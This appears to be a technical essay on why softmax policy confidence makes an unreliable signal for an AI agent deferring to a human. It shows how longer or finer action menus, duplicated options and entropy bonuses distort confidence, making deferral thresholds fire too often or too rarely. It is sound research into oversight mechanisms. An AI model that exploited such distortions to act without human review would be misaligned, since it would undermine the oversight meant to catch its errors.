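# How action-space granularity distorts policy confidence as a signal for deferring to humans

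## Deferring to a human when confidence is low

Confidence-based deferral divides decisions between an automated system and a person. The system computes a number for how confident it is in its next action and hands the decision to a human if that number is below a fixed threshold. Statisticians had worked out the theory for pattern recognition by 1970. Developers now apply the method to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that answer messages, operate software or move robots.

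A fixed confidence threshold for deferring to a human is useful only if the same confidence value corresponds to about the same risk of error wherever the system works. The usual confidence scores come from the probabilities the system assigns to its available actions. These probabilities depend on how many actions the designer listed, how finely the actions divide the possible behaviour, and how many of them are acceptable. A longer or finer list can lower every probability without changing the chance of a mistake, and the system then interrupts people unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold to stop these interruptions may make the system act, in other settings, on cases that a person should have seen.

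### One email, four actions

Suppose an agent handles a company's incoming mail, and a supplier asks for another copy of the March invoice. The agent can reply with the invoice attached, reply that no such invoice exists, archive the message unanswered, or mark it as spam. These four actions form the menu, the set of actions available in this situation. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that divides a total probability of 1 among them.

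The network first gives each action a real number z(a), its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over every action b on the menu.

A softmax turns logits of 4.56, 0.69, 0 and 0 into probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Every option's logit enters the denominator, so the reply's probability of 0.96 depends on the other options as well as on its own logit. Current systems work this way. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of "decision models" that score all the options of a question in a single pass. The output layer has 255 slots; the model discards the scores of the slots that a question leaves empty and applies the softmax to the rest.

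We can compute several confidence scores from these four probabilities. The top probability is 0.96. The top-two margin, the gap between the most probable and second most probable actions, is 0.94. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures how spread out the distribution is. Here it is 0.21 nats, on a scale from zero for complete certainty to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for an even spread over four actions. High entropy means low confidence, so a rule based on entropy defers when entropy is above a threshold.

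In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the top probability as a simple baseline for other methods to beat. They also warned against reading it literally. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

### The cost of asking and the cost of a mistake

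Let c be the cost of asking, L the cost of a wrong action, and q the probability that the proposed action is right. Assume for now that a right action costs nothing and that the human always decides correctly. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and asking costs c. Acting is the cheaper course, or at least no dearer, when (1 − q)L ≤ c, which rearranges to

q ≥ 1 − c/L.

If asking a question carries a loss of 1 (a minute of the manager's time, say) and a wrong action carries a loss of 20, the threshold is 0.95. An agent that is right with probability 0.96 should act, because its expected loss from acting is 0.80, less than the loss from asking. At 0.90 the expected loss from acting is 2, twice the loss from asking, so the agent should ask.

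This is Chow's rule, after Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which treated the case where every mistake has the same loss. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) state the rule for any loss function, which is to decline to answer when even the best available answer has a higher expected loss than declining. They also prove that the same kind of rule applies when designers don't want to assign a loss to declining. Whether designers cap the error rate and maximize the share of automatic decisions, or fix that share and minimize errors, they should rank cases by expected loss and defer those above a single threshold.

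Chow's rule depends only on whether the estimated probability of being right exceeds a threshold, so an error in the estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

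In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) account for the human's own expected loss on each case instead of assuming the human is infallible. They call this approach learning to defer. If the human errs with probability h, acting is at least as good as deferring when q ≥ 1 − h − c/L, so a human error rate of 2% lowers the threshold in the email example from 0.95 to 0.93.

Agents also complicate c and L. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that two situations can carry the same risk of failure even though a quick question would prevent failure in one and come too late in the other. A threshold of 0.95 therefore applies only to decisions with a particular c and L. Holding both fixed lets us examine the remaining quantity, q, by itself.

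### Choice probability and acceptability

In the cost rule, q is the action's acceptability, the probability that the responsible human would approve it. The softmax gives π(a), the probability that the policy would choose the action. Substituting π(a) for q is so common that it is easy to miss.

The probability that a policy chooses an action is not, in general, the probability that the action is acceptable. Choice probabilities over a menu sum to 1, while acceptability probabilities sum to the expected number of acceptable actions, which can be anywhere from zero to the length of the menu. Suppose the assistant could also forward the invoice request to the accounts department, and the manager would approve of each action with probability 0.96. The acceptability probabilities then sum to 1.92, but any policy must give at least one of the two actions a probability of 0.5 or less.

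The probability a policy gives an action matches the chance that the action is acceptable under three conditions. First, exactly one action on the menu is acceptable. Second, the policy is calibrated, meaning that of all the actions to which it gives probability 0.96, 96% are the acceptable one. Third, someone has checked that calibration on the same kind of menu. Digit recognition comes close to meeting these conditions because each image shows one digit and there are always ten candidates, but office work mostly does not.

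*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only the first condition fails. In its example, a language model answers two questions 20 times each and is right 18 times on both. The first question asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol. All 18 right answers are "acetaminophen", so agreement among the samples gives a confidence of 0.9. The second asks for a headache drug sold over the counter. Six of the right answers are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of 0.3 and ibuprofen would get 0.6. Agreement among samples estimates the choice probability, which falls when the right answers are split between two drugs, although the model is right just as often.

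Wang and colleagues found the same thing with a set of 12,000 factual questions they built, which had one, two, four or six correct answers. They used the same templates throughout to keep the difficulty comparable. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six, while its agreement score fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

Better training would not necessarily close the gap. Suppose half of the office staff answer invoice requests themselves, the other half forward them to accounts, and a network learns from their records. A network that copied the staff perfectly would give each action a probability of 0.5. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of what a staff member would do, but the top probability of 0.5 would not indicate whether the manager would object.

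Allahyar and colleagues explain their model with a customer-service request that has the same structure. A parcel arrived damaged, and the illustrative output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for requesting more information. In a shop where a refund and a replacement are both always acceptable, the refund is certain to be acceptable, but a threshold of 0.95 would still send the case to a person.

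Calibration can also fail by itself, usually by making confidence too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports little difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. The models were also more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user had supplied it. A score can therefore be too low because several actions are good, or too high because the model is overconfident. In a given application these errors may partly cancel, which makes them harder to notice.

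### What the standard measures can show

Two quantities describe a threshold's effect. The error rate when acting is the share of unacceptable actions among those the system takes without asking, and the autonomy rate is the share of all decisions it makes without asking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) formally defines them as selective risk and coverage, the names used in most of the literature. Coverage has another meaning for conformal sets, which are sets of options built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. For GLiDE, accepting every answer gives an error rate of 18.5%. A threshold of 0.8 lowers this to 5.0% at an autonomy rate of 68%, and a threshold of 0.9 lowers it to 2.6% at 56%.

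The error rate when acting and the total number of mistakes are different measures. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap model that passes doubtful questions to an expensive one. If the expensive model never errs, raising the threshold can only reduce total mistakes or leave them unchanged, because the cheap model answers less often. This is true even if the confidence scores are random, though random scores would leave the error rate when acting flat. If the expensive model errs too, total mistakes can rise.

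Calibration error measures the gap between confidence scores and results. Decisions are sorted into bins by score, and the error is the average, weighted by bin size, of the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct decisions. Lin and colleagues observe that a system that always reports its overall success rate has a calibration error of zero, even though its scores don't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The error also depends on the choice of bin boundaries.

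AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a confidence score separates right decisions from wrong ones. Ignoring ties, it is the probability that a randomly drawn right decision has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 means guesswork and 1 means perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted it because it does not require choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a particular threshold is a good one. Halving or squaring every score preserves the order of the decisions, and therefore the AUROC, but can completely change which decisions score above 0.95.

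This example uses three invented mailboxes, each with 100 decisions, 90 right and 10 wrong. The deferral threshold is 0.95, and calibration error is computed with ten equal-width bins.

| Mailbox | Score when right | Score when wrong | AUROC | Calibration error | Autonomy rate | Error rate when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.087 | 90% | 0% |
| Complaints | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.435 | 0% | undefined |
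| Invoices | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.087 | 100% | 10% |

The ranking is perfect in all three cases, but the threshold works as intended only in the first. In the second, the agent always defers to a human, and in the third it never does. Orders and invoices even have the same calibration error.

Real systems come close to the extremes of this table. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) reports that MedGemma-27B, a medical model, separated normal from abnormal studies with an AUROC of 0.921, yet labelled nearly every study abnormal at the default threshold of 0.5. This AUROC measures separation between two diagnostic classes rather than between right and wrong decisions, but the arithmetic is the same.

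*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) addresses deferral more directly. It tested one model, which at a confidence of 0.9 or more was wrong on 3.9% of answers in a biology question set, 7.5% in a cybersecurity set and 38.1% in a set about the scientific literature. The last figure is based on only 21 answers, but its 95% interval of 21% to 59% is still well above the other two rates. Ranking answers by confidence was still useful, since deferring the least confident 40% raised accuracy from 85.2% to 97.1% in biology and from 63.4% to 78.9% in cybersecurity.

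Computing one AUROC over a mixture of contexts is a harder test, because right decisions from one context must then also rank above wrong ones from another. Wang and colleagues found that for most methods AUROC declined as they mixed questions with more varied numbers of correct answers. Even a good AUROC on a mixture would not determine the threshold. Franc and colleagues prove that a score that ranks cases correctly is enough for an optimal rule, but the right threshold then depends on the distribution of cases. The cost rule gives the threshold in advance only when the score is the expected loss itself. Threshold transfer, which means that one threshold gives about the same error rate when the policy acts in different contexts, is therefore a stronger requirement than good ranking.

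### Four changes to a menu

A direct way to test a confidence score is to rewrite the menu so that the chosen action remains just as acceptable as before. A score that supports a fixed threshold should then keep its value. Four such changes to the email menu cover the main sources of distortion:

- Adding options nobody would pick. The menu gains entries such as translating the invoice request into Finnish or deleting the supplier's address.
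- Duplicating an option. "Reply with the invoice attached" appears a second time as "send the invoice in a reply".
- Dividing every option more finely. Each action becomes five, one for each of the next five minutes in which the agent could carry it out. The test is fair only if the manager does not care which minute it is.
- Adding an equally good course of action. The agent can now forward the request to the accounts department, and the manager would be just as happy with that.

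If the same reply is listed in two wordings and the policy divides the original 0.96 evenly between them, the top probability drops to 0.48, the margin drops from 0.94 to zero, and entropy rises from 0.21 to 0.87 nats. The reply is still acceptable with probability 0.96, so acting still has an expected cost of 0.80. But the top probability is now below the agent's threshold of 0.95, so the agent asks, at a cost of 1.

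## How the number of options changes action probabilities

Adding options that nobody would pick can push the probability of the email agent's reply below its threshold, even though the reply is as acceptable as before. The reply has a logit of 4.56 and a probability of 0.96. Each new option with a logit of 0, the same as archiving the message or marking it as spam, adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, which starts at 99.6. One such option lowers the reply's probability to just over 0.95, and a second lowers it to 0.94, so the agent asks. With twenty, the probability is 0.80.

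### The arithmetic of dilution

A simpler menu shows how the effect grows. Suppose the best option's logit exceeds that of each of K − 1 equal rivals by a gap g. A softmax depends only on differences between logits, so setting the rivals' logits to 0 changes nothing, and the best option's probability is

p = e^g / (e^g + K − 1).

The table applies this to four menu lengths with g = 3, which makes the best option about 20 times as probable as any other. The last column gives the gap needed to keep the best option's probability at 0.9.

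| Options (K) | Top probability | Top-two margin | Entropy (nats) | Gap needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.30 | 4.39 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 3.36 | 6.09 |
| 729 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 6.54 | 8.79 |

All three confidence scores get worse down the table, although the best option's lead over each rival stays the same. For p to equal 0.9, the gap must be g = ln(9(K − 1)). When the number of options is already large, doubling it raises the required gap by only about 0.69, but a fixed gap still soon becomes too small.

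Equal rivals are a special case. In general, the total weight of the other options lowers the top probability, and an option far behind the best adds very little. If the useless additions to the email menu had logits of −5 instead of 0, it would take about 150 of them to bring the reply's probability below 0.95. A second wording of the reply would lower it far more, because it would have the same logit as the original.

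A network could in principle avoid dilution by learning larger logit gaps for longer action lists. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a limit on this. If the highest and lowest of n logits differ by at most δ, every probability lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. With δ fixed, every probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the list grows.

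The proof was written about attention, the operation in a language model that uses a softmax to distribute weight over parts of the input, but it applies to any softmax. The researchers also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It concentrated its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weights spread out towards uniform as the number of items was repeatedly doubled. In two of Google's Gemma language models, the spread δ averaged 5.69 and 5.82 across attention heads on a file of about 4,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. An option that leads every rival by 5.69 has a probability of at least 0.9 only if there are 33 or fewer options.

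The spread of a policy's action logits may be quite different, but the experiment suggests that dilution will be worst for networks trained on few options and later given many more. Training on 700-option menus encourages a network to learn a logit gap of nearly 9. Training on ten options does not, so the network's probabilities can fall sharply when a developer later connects the agent to several hundred new tools.

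### When confidence should fall

Some of the fall in confidence can be justified. Suppose the agent must choose which file to attach, and the folder holds 50 similarly named invoices instead of two. The agent will pick the wrong one more often, and its confidence should reflect that. If exactly one file is right, and the leading candidate is 20 times as likely to be right as each of the others, the formula above gives the correct probability of success, 0.29 at K = 50. But if the 48 added options are actions that no manager would approve and the agent would never choose, the error rate doesn't change, and the entire fall from 0.95 to 0.29 is distortion.

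This comparison assumes that the agent proposes its most probable action. An agent that samples its action from the policy would take a different action 71% of the time at K = 50, so dilution would cause errors as well as lower the score.

An experimenter can measure the distortion by adding options and checking how much more average confidence falls than accuracy. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) ran this comparison in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, using BEAR, a collection of 7,731 facts with lists of candidate answers. For each candidate, they wrote a complete statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and computed the log-probability that a language model gave it. They applied a softmax to turn these values into probabilities across the candidates, and used the highest probability as the confidence score. Some facts had 60 candidates each, and from these the researchers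 drew shorter lists at random, three times for each length.

Confidence and accuracy both fell as the number of options grew, but at different rates. In models with fewer than a billion parameters that predict text word by word, such as Qwen3.5-0.8B and gpt2-medium, confidence fell faster. These models had been overconfident, so this brought confidence closer to accuracy and reduced the calibration error. In Qwen3.5-4B and bert-base-cased, accuracy fell faster while there were few options, and the calibration error rose. For the larger word-by-word models and models trained to fill in blanks, the error levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

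Kissling and colleagues conclude that a robust confidence estimate requires a fairly large number of wrong answers to compare against. A less encouraging interpretation, at least for the small models, is that dilution happened to lower scores that were too high. A threshold tuned on lists of five would still give a different error rate on lists of 60.

Results from a second benchmark, FACTOR, support the view that list length itself matters. FACTOR offers only four options per question, and the word-by-word models had an average calibration error of 0.475 on it, against 0.213 on BEAR. When the researchers cut BEAR's lists to five options, most of this gap disappeared for models of similar accuracy. For example, gpt2-large was right 49.0% of the time on the shortened BEAR lists, with a calibration error of 0.33, while opt-6.7b was right 49.3% of the time on FACTOR, with an error of 0.323.

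Longer lists can also worsen the ranking of cases, as an older result from image recognition shows. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained a classifier on subsets of 50 to 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested whether a low top probability could identify images that belonged to none of the classes. For each number of classes, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. That threshold also accepted 17.34% of unfamiliar images at 50 classes and 76.94% at 1,000.

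This rise is partly due to similarity between classes. Many of the 1,000 classes look alike, so some familiar images also get low top probabilities and become hard to tell from unfamiliar ones. Part of the loss of confidence was therefore justified. If dilution had shrunk every top probability by the same factor, resetting the threshold would have restored the original result, but here no threshold could. Huang and Li instead sorted the classes into eight groups, each with its own softmax and an extra "others" option. With all 1,000 classes, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images that got through to 40%.

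### A controller with 729 configurations

Dilution also appeared in a system whose developer considered using its confidence score for deferral. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, built a controller that selects what a language model sees before it starts a task. The controller chose one of 729 configurations, each combining settings such as prompt style, retrieval policy and the number of steps allowed. Its confidence score was the softmax probability of the chosen configuration.

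Paul tested two kinds of controller. One estimated the value of each configuration, and the other adjusted the choice probabilities directly. Both had a mean confidence of 0.0014, but their success rates were 0.64 and 0.58. Because the confidence scores were so close to zero, the calibration error of 0.607 was almost the same as the overall success rate. Any deferral threshold near 0.95 would have sent every task to a person.

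The figure 0.0014 is 1/729, rounded. The controllers had barely learned to favor any configuration over another, which is unsurprising because each of the four runs lasted only 60 tasks, too few to try all 729 configurations even once. Reward fell slightly over three of the runs. The experiment covered 240 tasks in one domain with one small model, qwen2.5:7b, so its results describe an almost untrained policy with many options. It is still unclear how much having that many options would affect a well-trained controller.

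Using fewer configurations would not have solved the problem either. If the controller had chosen among ten and had learned no preference among them, its confidence would have been 0.1, still far below a success rate of about 0.6, because many configurations can succeed at the same task. The second controller chose nearly uniformly at random from 729 configurations and succeeded 58% of the time, which implies that about 420 of them would have worked on an average task.

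Paul suggests two corrections but has not tested them. One rescales the scores using held-out tasks, and the other replaces the softmax probability with the difference in estimated value between the two best configurations. This difference would not shrink merely because the list is long. Neither correction can distinguish between configurations that the controller has not yet learned to tell apart.

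### How an entropy bonus builds the option count into the policy

More training normally widens the gap between good and bad actions, but a common training method stops the widening at a fixed point. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards for what it does. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Let Q(a) be the expected reward from action a, including what follows it, and let τ, called the temperature, set the strength of the bonus. The policy then maximizes

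Σ π(a)Q(a) + τH(π),

and the solution is a softmax with π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ).

The gap in the dilution formula is now the best action's advantage in expected reward divided by τ. If the best of 729 actions has an expected reward 3τ higher than each of the others, the ideal policy gives it a probability of 0.03. A network that had learned every expected reward exactly would give it the same probability. The low probability comes from the training objective and does not indicate uncertainty about which action is best.

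Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, measure the strength of this effect by the range of the bonus, which is the difference between the largest and smallest bonus a policy can receive. For entropy over K actions, the range is ln K. A completely random policy receives a bonus of 0.69τ with two actions and 6.59τ with 729. The bonus therefore pushes the policy harder towards randomness in states with more actions. The researchers prove that the range also grows with the number of actions for a broad class of similar bonuses.

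The option count can also affect decisions at which the menu has not changed. In an example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, the agent starts with two actions. One leads straight to the end, and the other leads to a second state, from which n different actions lead to the end. All n + 1 paths earn the same reward r. The calculation runs backwards:

1. At the second state no further reward is available, so the best policy is uniform and collects a bonus of τ ln n.
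2. At the start, the direct action is therefore worth r, and the other is worth r + τ ln n.
3. The softmax gives the direct action a probability of e^(r/τ) / (e^(r/τ) + n·e^(r/τ)) = 1/(n + 1).

The direct action has a probability of 0.1 with nine continuations and 0.01 with 99, although both first steps are equally good and there are only two options at the start. A monitor that adjusted its confidence score for the current number of options, K, would not correct this, because K = 2 in every case.

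Loops make the attraction stronger. In a second example, one action ends the task, n others return the agent to the same state, and every action gives reward r. The ending action has probability 1 − n·exp(r/τ). With a penalty of 1 per step and τ = 0.4, that probability is 0.92 with one loop and 0.015 with twelve. With thirteen, the bonus for continuing outweighs the penalty, and the calculation has no finite solution.

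Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of up to hundreds of thousands. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives a bound on how far a policy trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the best policy. For a single decision among K actions, m of which are equally good and best, part of the bound is the bonus strength multiplied by ln(K/m). With 100,000 actions, ln(K/m) is 11.5 when one action is best and 8.8 when fifteen are. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when fewer were.

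The resulting loss of confidence can be extreme. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, its probabilities for the first token of an answer were almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, and its solutions were largely meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause this collapse. Because the low confidence accompanied real failure, deferring to a human would have been appropriate. Jiang and colleagues, like Shen, reduce the problem by computing the bonus over only the more probable tokens, so the policy can't increase the bonus by spreading probability over thousands of useless tokens.

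### Dividing the temperature by ln K

Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the bonus by its range. For entropy, this means replacing the temperature τ with τ/ln K at each state, so that choosing uniformly at random gives a bonus of τ regardless of how many actions are available.

In the path example, the second state is then worth τ for any n of at least 2. The start has two actions and a temperature of τ/ln 2, so the advantage of τ makes the longer route twice as probable as the direct one. The direct action therefore has a probability of 1/3 for any such n. The correction does not restore an even split, because a later choice still earns a bonus.

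The researchers tested the change in three settings. The first was a grid in which an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner. Each additional dimension adds two actions. With the ordinary bonus, the time to reach the corner became very large above six dimensions, while the corrected version continued to work. The loop calculation predicts almost exactly this limit if we ignore the experiment's slight discounting of future rewards. At the experiment's temperature of 0.4, twelve actions with a reward of −1 give a sum of 12·exp(−2.5) = 0.985, and fourteen give 1.15, which is above the critical value of 1.

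They also used the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated movement tasks with continuous actions. With a fixed temperature, the correction did not reduce rewards and often raised them. A widely used alternative adjusts the temperature until the policy reaches a target entropy of −1 per action dimension. When the permitted actions covered too narrow an interval, no policy could reach that target, so the temperature climbed and learning failed. (For actions between −0.1 and 0.1, the maximum is ln 0.2 = −1.61 per dimension.)

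The third task was to design drug molecules by adding fragments one at a time, and the number of possible additions varied from step to step. The ordinary bonus drew the policy towards partial molecules with many possible additions. The corrected bonus achieved a higher median reward than the ordinary one or a rival method designed for the task. These experiments measured reward and, for the molecules, variety, but none tested whether the policy's probabilities could support a deferral threshold.

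Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2021) had earlier tried the same correction in *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks*. The number of actions in their problems varied from state to state, so they divided the entropy term by ln K, leaving out states with a single action, where ln K is zero. They reported that their tests were inconclusive about any benefit. Even with this normalization, they raised the bonus coefficient from 0.3 to 2.0 as a simulated computer network grew from 5 to 160 machines. Total reward also grew with the network, so the increase does not show whether the correction was working.

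For confidence scores, the correction works well at one particular gap, when the leading option's logit exceeds its rivals' by g = 1. In the earlier menu with one leading option and K − 1 equal rivals, with τ = 1, dividing the temperature by ln K multiplies every logit by ln K. This turns e^g into K^g, so the top probability becomes K^g / (K^g + K − 1). When g = 1, this is K/(2K − 1), which stays between 0.50 and 0.67 for every K of at least 2.

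| Gap | Temperature | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 729 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1/ln K | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1/ln K | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1/ln K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

With a gap of 0.5, confidence still falls as the number of options grows, and with a gap of 2 it rises towards certainty. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that the boundary between these behaviours is sharp for attention weights, which have the same form. As the list grows, the leading item's weight tends to zero below the critical gap and to one above it. At the critical gap, here g = 1, it tends to one half. A policy's gaps vary from one decision to the next, so a fixed threshold applied to the corrected probabilities would still be sensitive to the number of options.

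Dividing the softmax temperature by ln K, where K is the number of actions, has another weakness. Adding hopeless actions can make the agent look nearly certain. Suppose the best action scores 1 higher than each of three rivals, and a developer adds 725 actions that score 20 lower than the best. The ordinary softmax gives the best action a probability of 0.48 before and after the change, because the added actions carry almost no weight. With the temperature divided by ln K, its probability rises from 0.57 to 0.996, although its lead over the three rivals hasn't changed.

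*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) gives a more general rule that explains the failure. Let N(t) be the number of options within a distance t of the best logit, counting the best one. The scaling factor for the logits is then on the order of the largest value of ln N(t)/t. For equal rivals at a gap of 1, this is ln K, which matches the correction. In the example with three serious rivals, it is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, with or without the 725 hopeless actions.

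Their measurements on attention also varied widely. They multiplied the logits in the language model Qwen-7B-Chat by different powers of ln n, and powers between 2 and 2.5 gave the best predictions on texts longer than those it was trained on. In a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers from scratch, the best-fitting power was between 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing the temperature by ln K corresponds to a power of 1.

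## How dividing actions more finely changes action probabilities

A designer can also enlarge the action set by listing one action in several versions. The effect depends on how the policy computes its probabilities. In a policy that preserves probability mass, the versions split the action's original probability, so each version gets less but the total stays the same. A language model writing a reply works this way, because its probability of sending the invoice doesn't depend on how many phrasings of the reply are counted separately. In a softmax over separately scored options, each version adds its own term to the denominator, so the action's total probability rises and every other action's probability falls.

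The table shows both kinds of policy on the email menu, in one case with the reply split into two wordings and in the other with "mark as spam" split into ten kinds of spam. Under separate scoring, every version has the same logit as the original action.

| Menu | Policy | Top probability | Reply, total | Spam, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four actions | Either | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Reply in two wordings | Preserves mass | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
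| Reply in two wordings | Scores separately | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Ten kinds of spam | Preserves mass | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Ten kinds of spam | Scores separately | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

When the reply has two wordings, the top probability falls by about half under both policies, and the agent asks. When the spam option has ten versions, only the separately scored policy changes. Its confidence score changes, and an agent that samples its actions from it would also be nine times as likely to treat the supplier's request as spam.

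Separate scoring can also make an agent too confident. Suppose the reply has a probability of 0.90, which is low enough that the agent should ask. If the reply is listed in three wordings, their combined share of the weight rises from 9 in 10 to 27 in 28, or 0.96. A monitor that added the probabilities of the three wordings would let the agent act, although the agent has no new information about the email.

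### Red bus, blue bus

Economists know this problem from forecasting how people travel. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red, which makes no difference to the commuter. A softmax gives three equally attractive options a probability of 1/3 each, so the predicted probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and that of taking a bus rises to 2/3. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the example of a forecast that a city could raise public transport's share of trips from 50% to 66% by repainting buses. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) traces the example to the economists Gérard Debreu and Daniel McFadden.

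The softmax makes this forecast because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the two options' own logits:

π(a)/π(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b)).

This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The car and the blue bus started at 1 to 1, so they must stay at 1 to 1 when any other option is added, and the red bus has to take probability equally from both. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for that year's economics prize, notes that the property is useful in practice because it lets researchers compare two alternatives using data only on people who chose one or the other. It also credits Debreu with first pointing out, in 1960, that the property fails when a new option closely resembles an old one.

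McFadden's derivation of the softmax shows that the error comes from an independence assumption. In the derivation, a traveller chooses the option with the highest value, which is the sum of a part the analyst can predict and a random part the analyst cannot see. If the random parts are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choice probabilities are exactly a softmax. Having two buses then gives the traveller two independent chances of preferring a bus to the car. But the buses share fares, waiting times and comfort, so someone who dislikes one will usually dislike the other.

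Nested logit, which the prize paper credits to Moshe Ben-Akiva (1973) and McFadden (1978), repairs this by putting similar options in a group, or nest. In the bus example, with λ between 0 and 1 measuring how independent the two buses are, the calculation has three steps:

1. Within the nest, a softmax divides the bus passengers equally between red and blue.
2. The nest as a whole gets the logit of a single bus plus λ ln 2, a bonus for offering two chances.
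3. A second softmax chooses between the car and the nest, which gives P(car) = 1/(1 + 2^λ).

With λ = 1, the buses are independent and the car's probability is 1/3, as before. As λ approaches 0, the buses become perfect substitutes and the car's probability returns to 1/2. Analysts estimate λ from data. In an airline example with 2,544 observations, Bierlaire puts the two types of one-stop itinerary in a nest and finds λ ≈ 0.55, which implies a correlation of 1 − λ² ≈ 0.70 between their random parts. A statistical test rejects the ordinary softmax. At that λ, two equally attractive one-stop itineraries would together have 1.46 times the weight of one, compared with twice under the ordinary softmax.

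For the email agent, a nest with λ near 0 returns the reply's total probability to 0.96. Each wording still has only 0.48, so nesting doesn't improve the top probability unless the monitor computes it over nests, which amounts to grouping equivalent actions. Nested logit also requires someone to decide in advance which options belong together.

The same assumption enters language models through training on human preferences. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes an example in which people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, and the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet. A softmax model of human choice gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 when "cat" is the only other option, but 1/3 when "feline" is added. An alternative model in the paper keeps "dog" at 1/2.

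### Paraphrased options in real models

Models that score a list of options could in principle behave either way. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They took 547 customer requests for which the model gave some probability to both the right label and a wrong one, and added a paraphrase of the wrong label to the options.

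The right label's average probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas separate scoring would have lowered it to about 0.49. Jev therefore came close to preserving mass, but it gave the paraphrase only about a third of the two wordings' joint probability. In a quarter of cases, the paraphrase scored higher than the original. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, came much closer to the red-bus/blue-bus result. The right label's log-odds against the two wordings together fell by 0.56, compared with the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 predicted for an exact copy.

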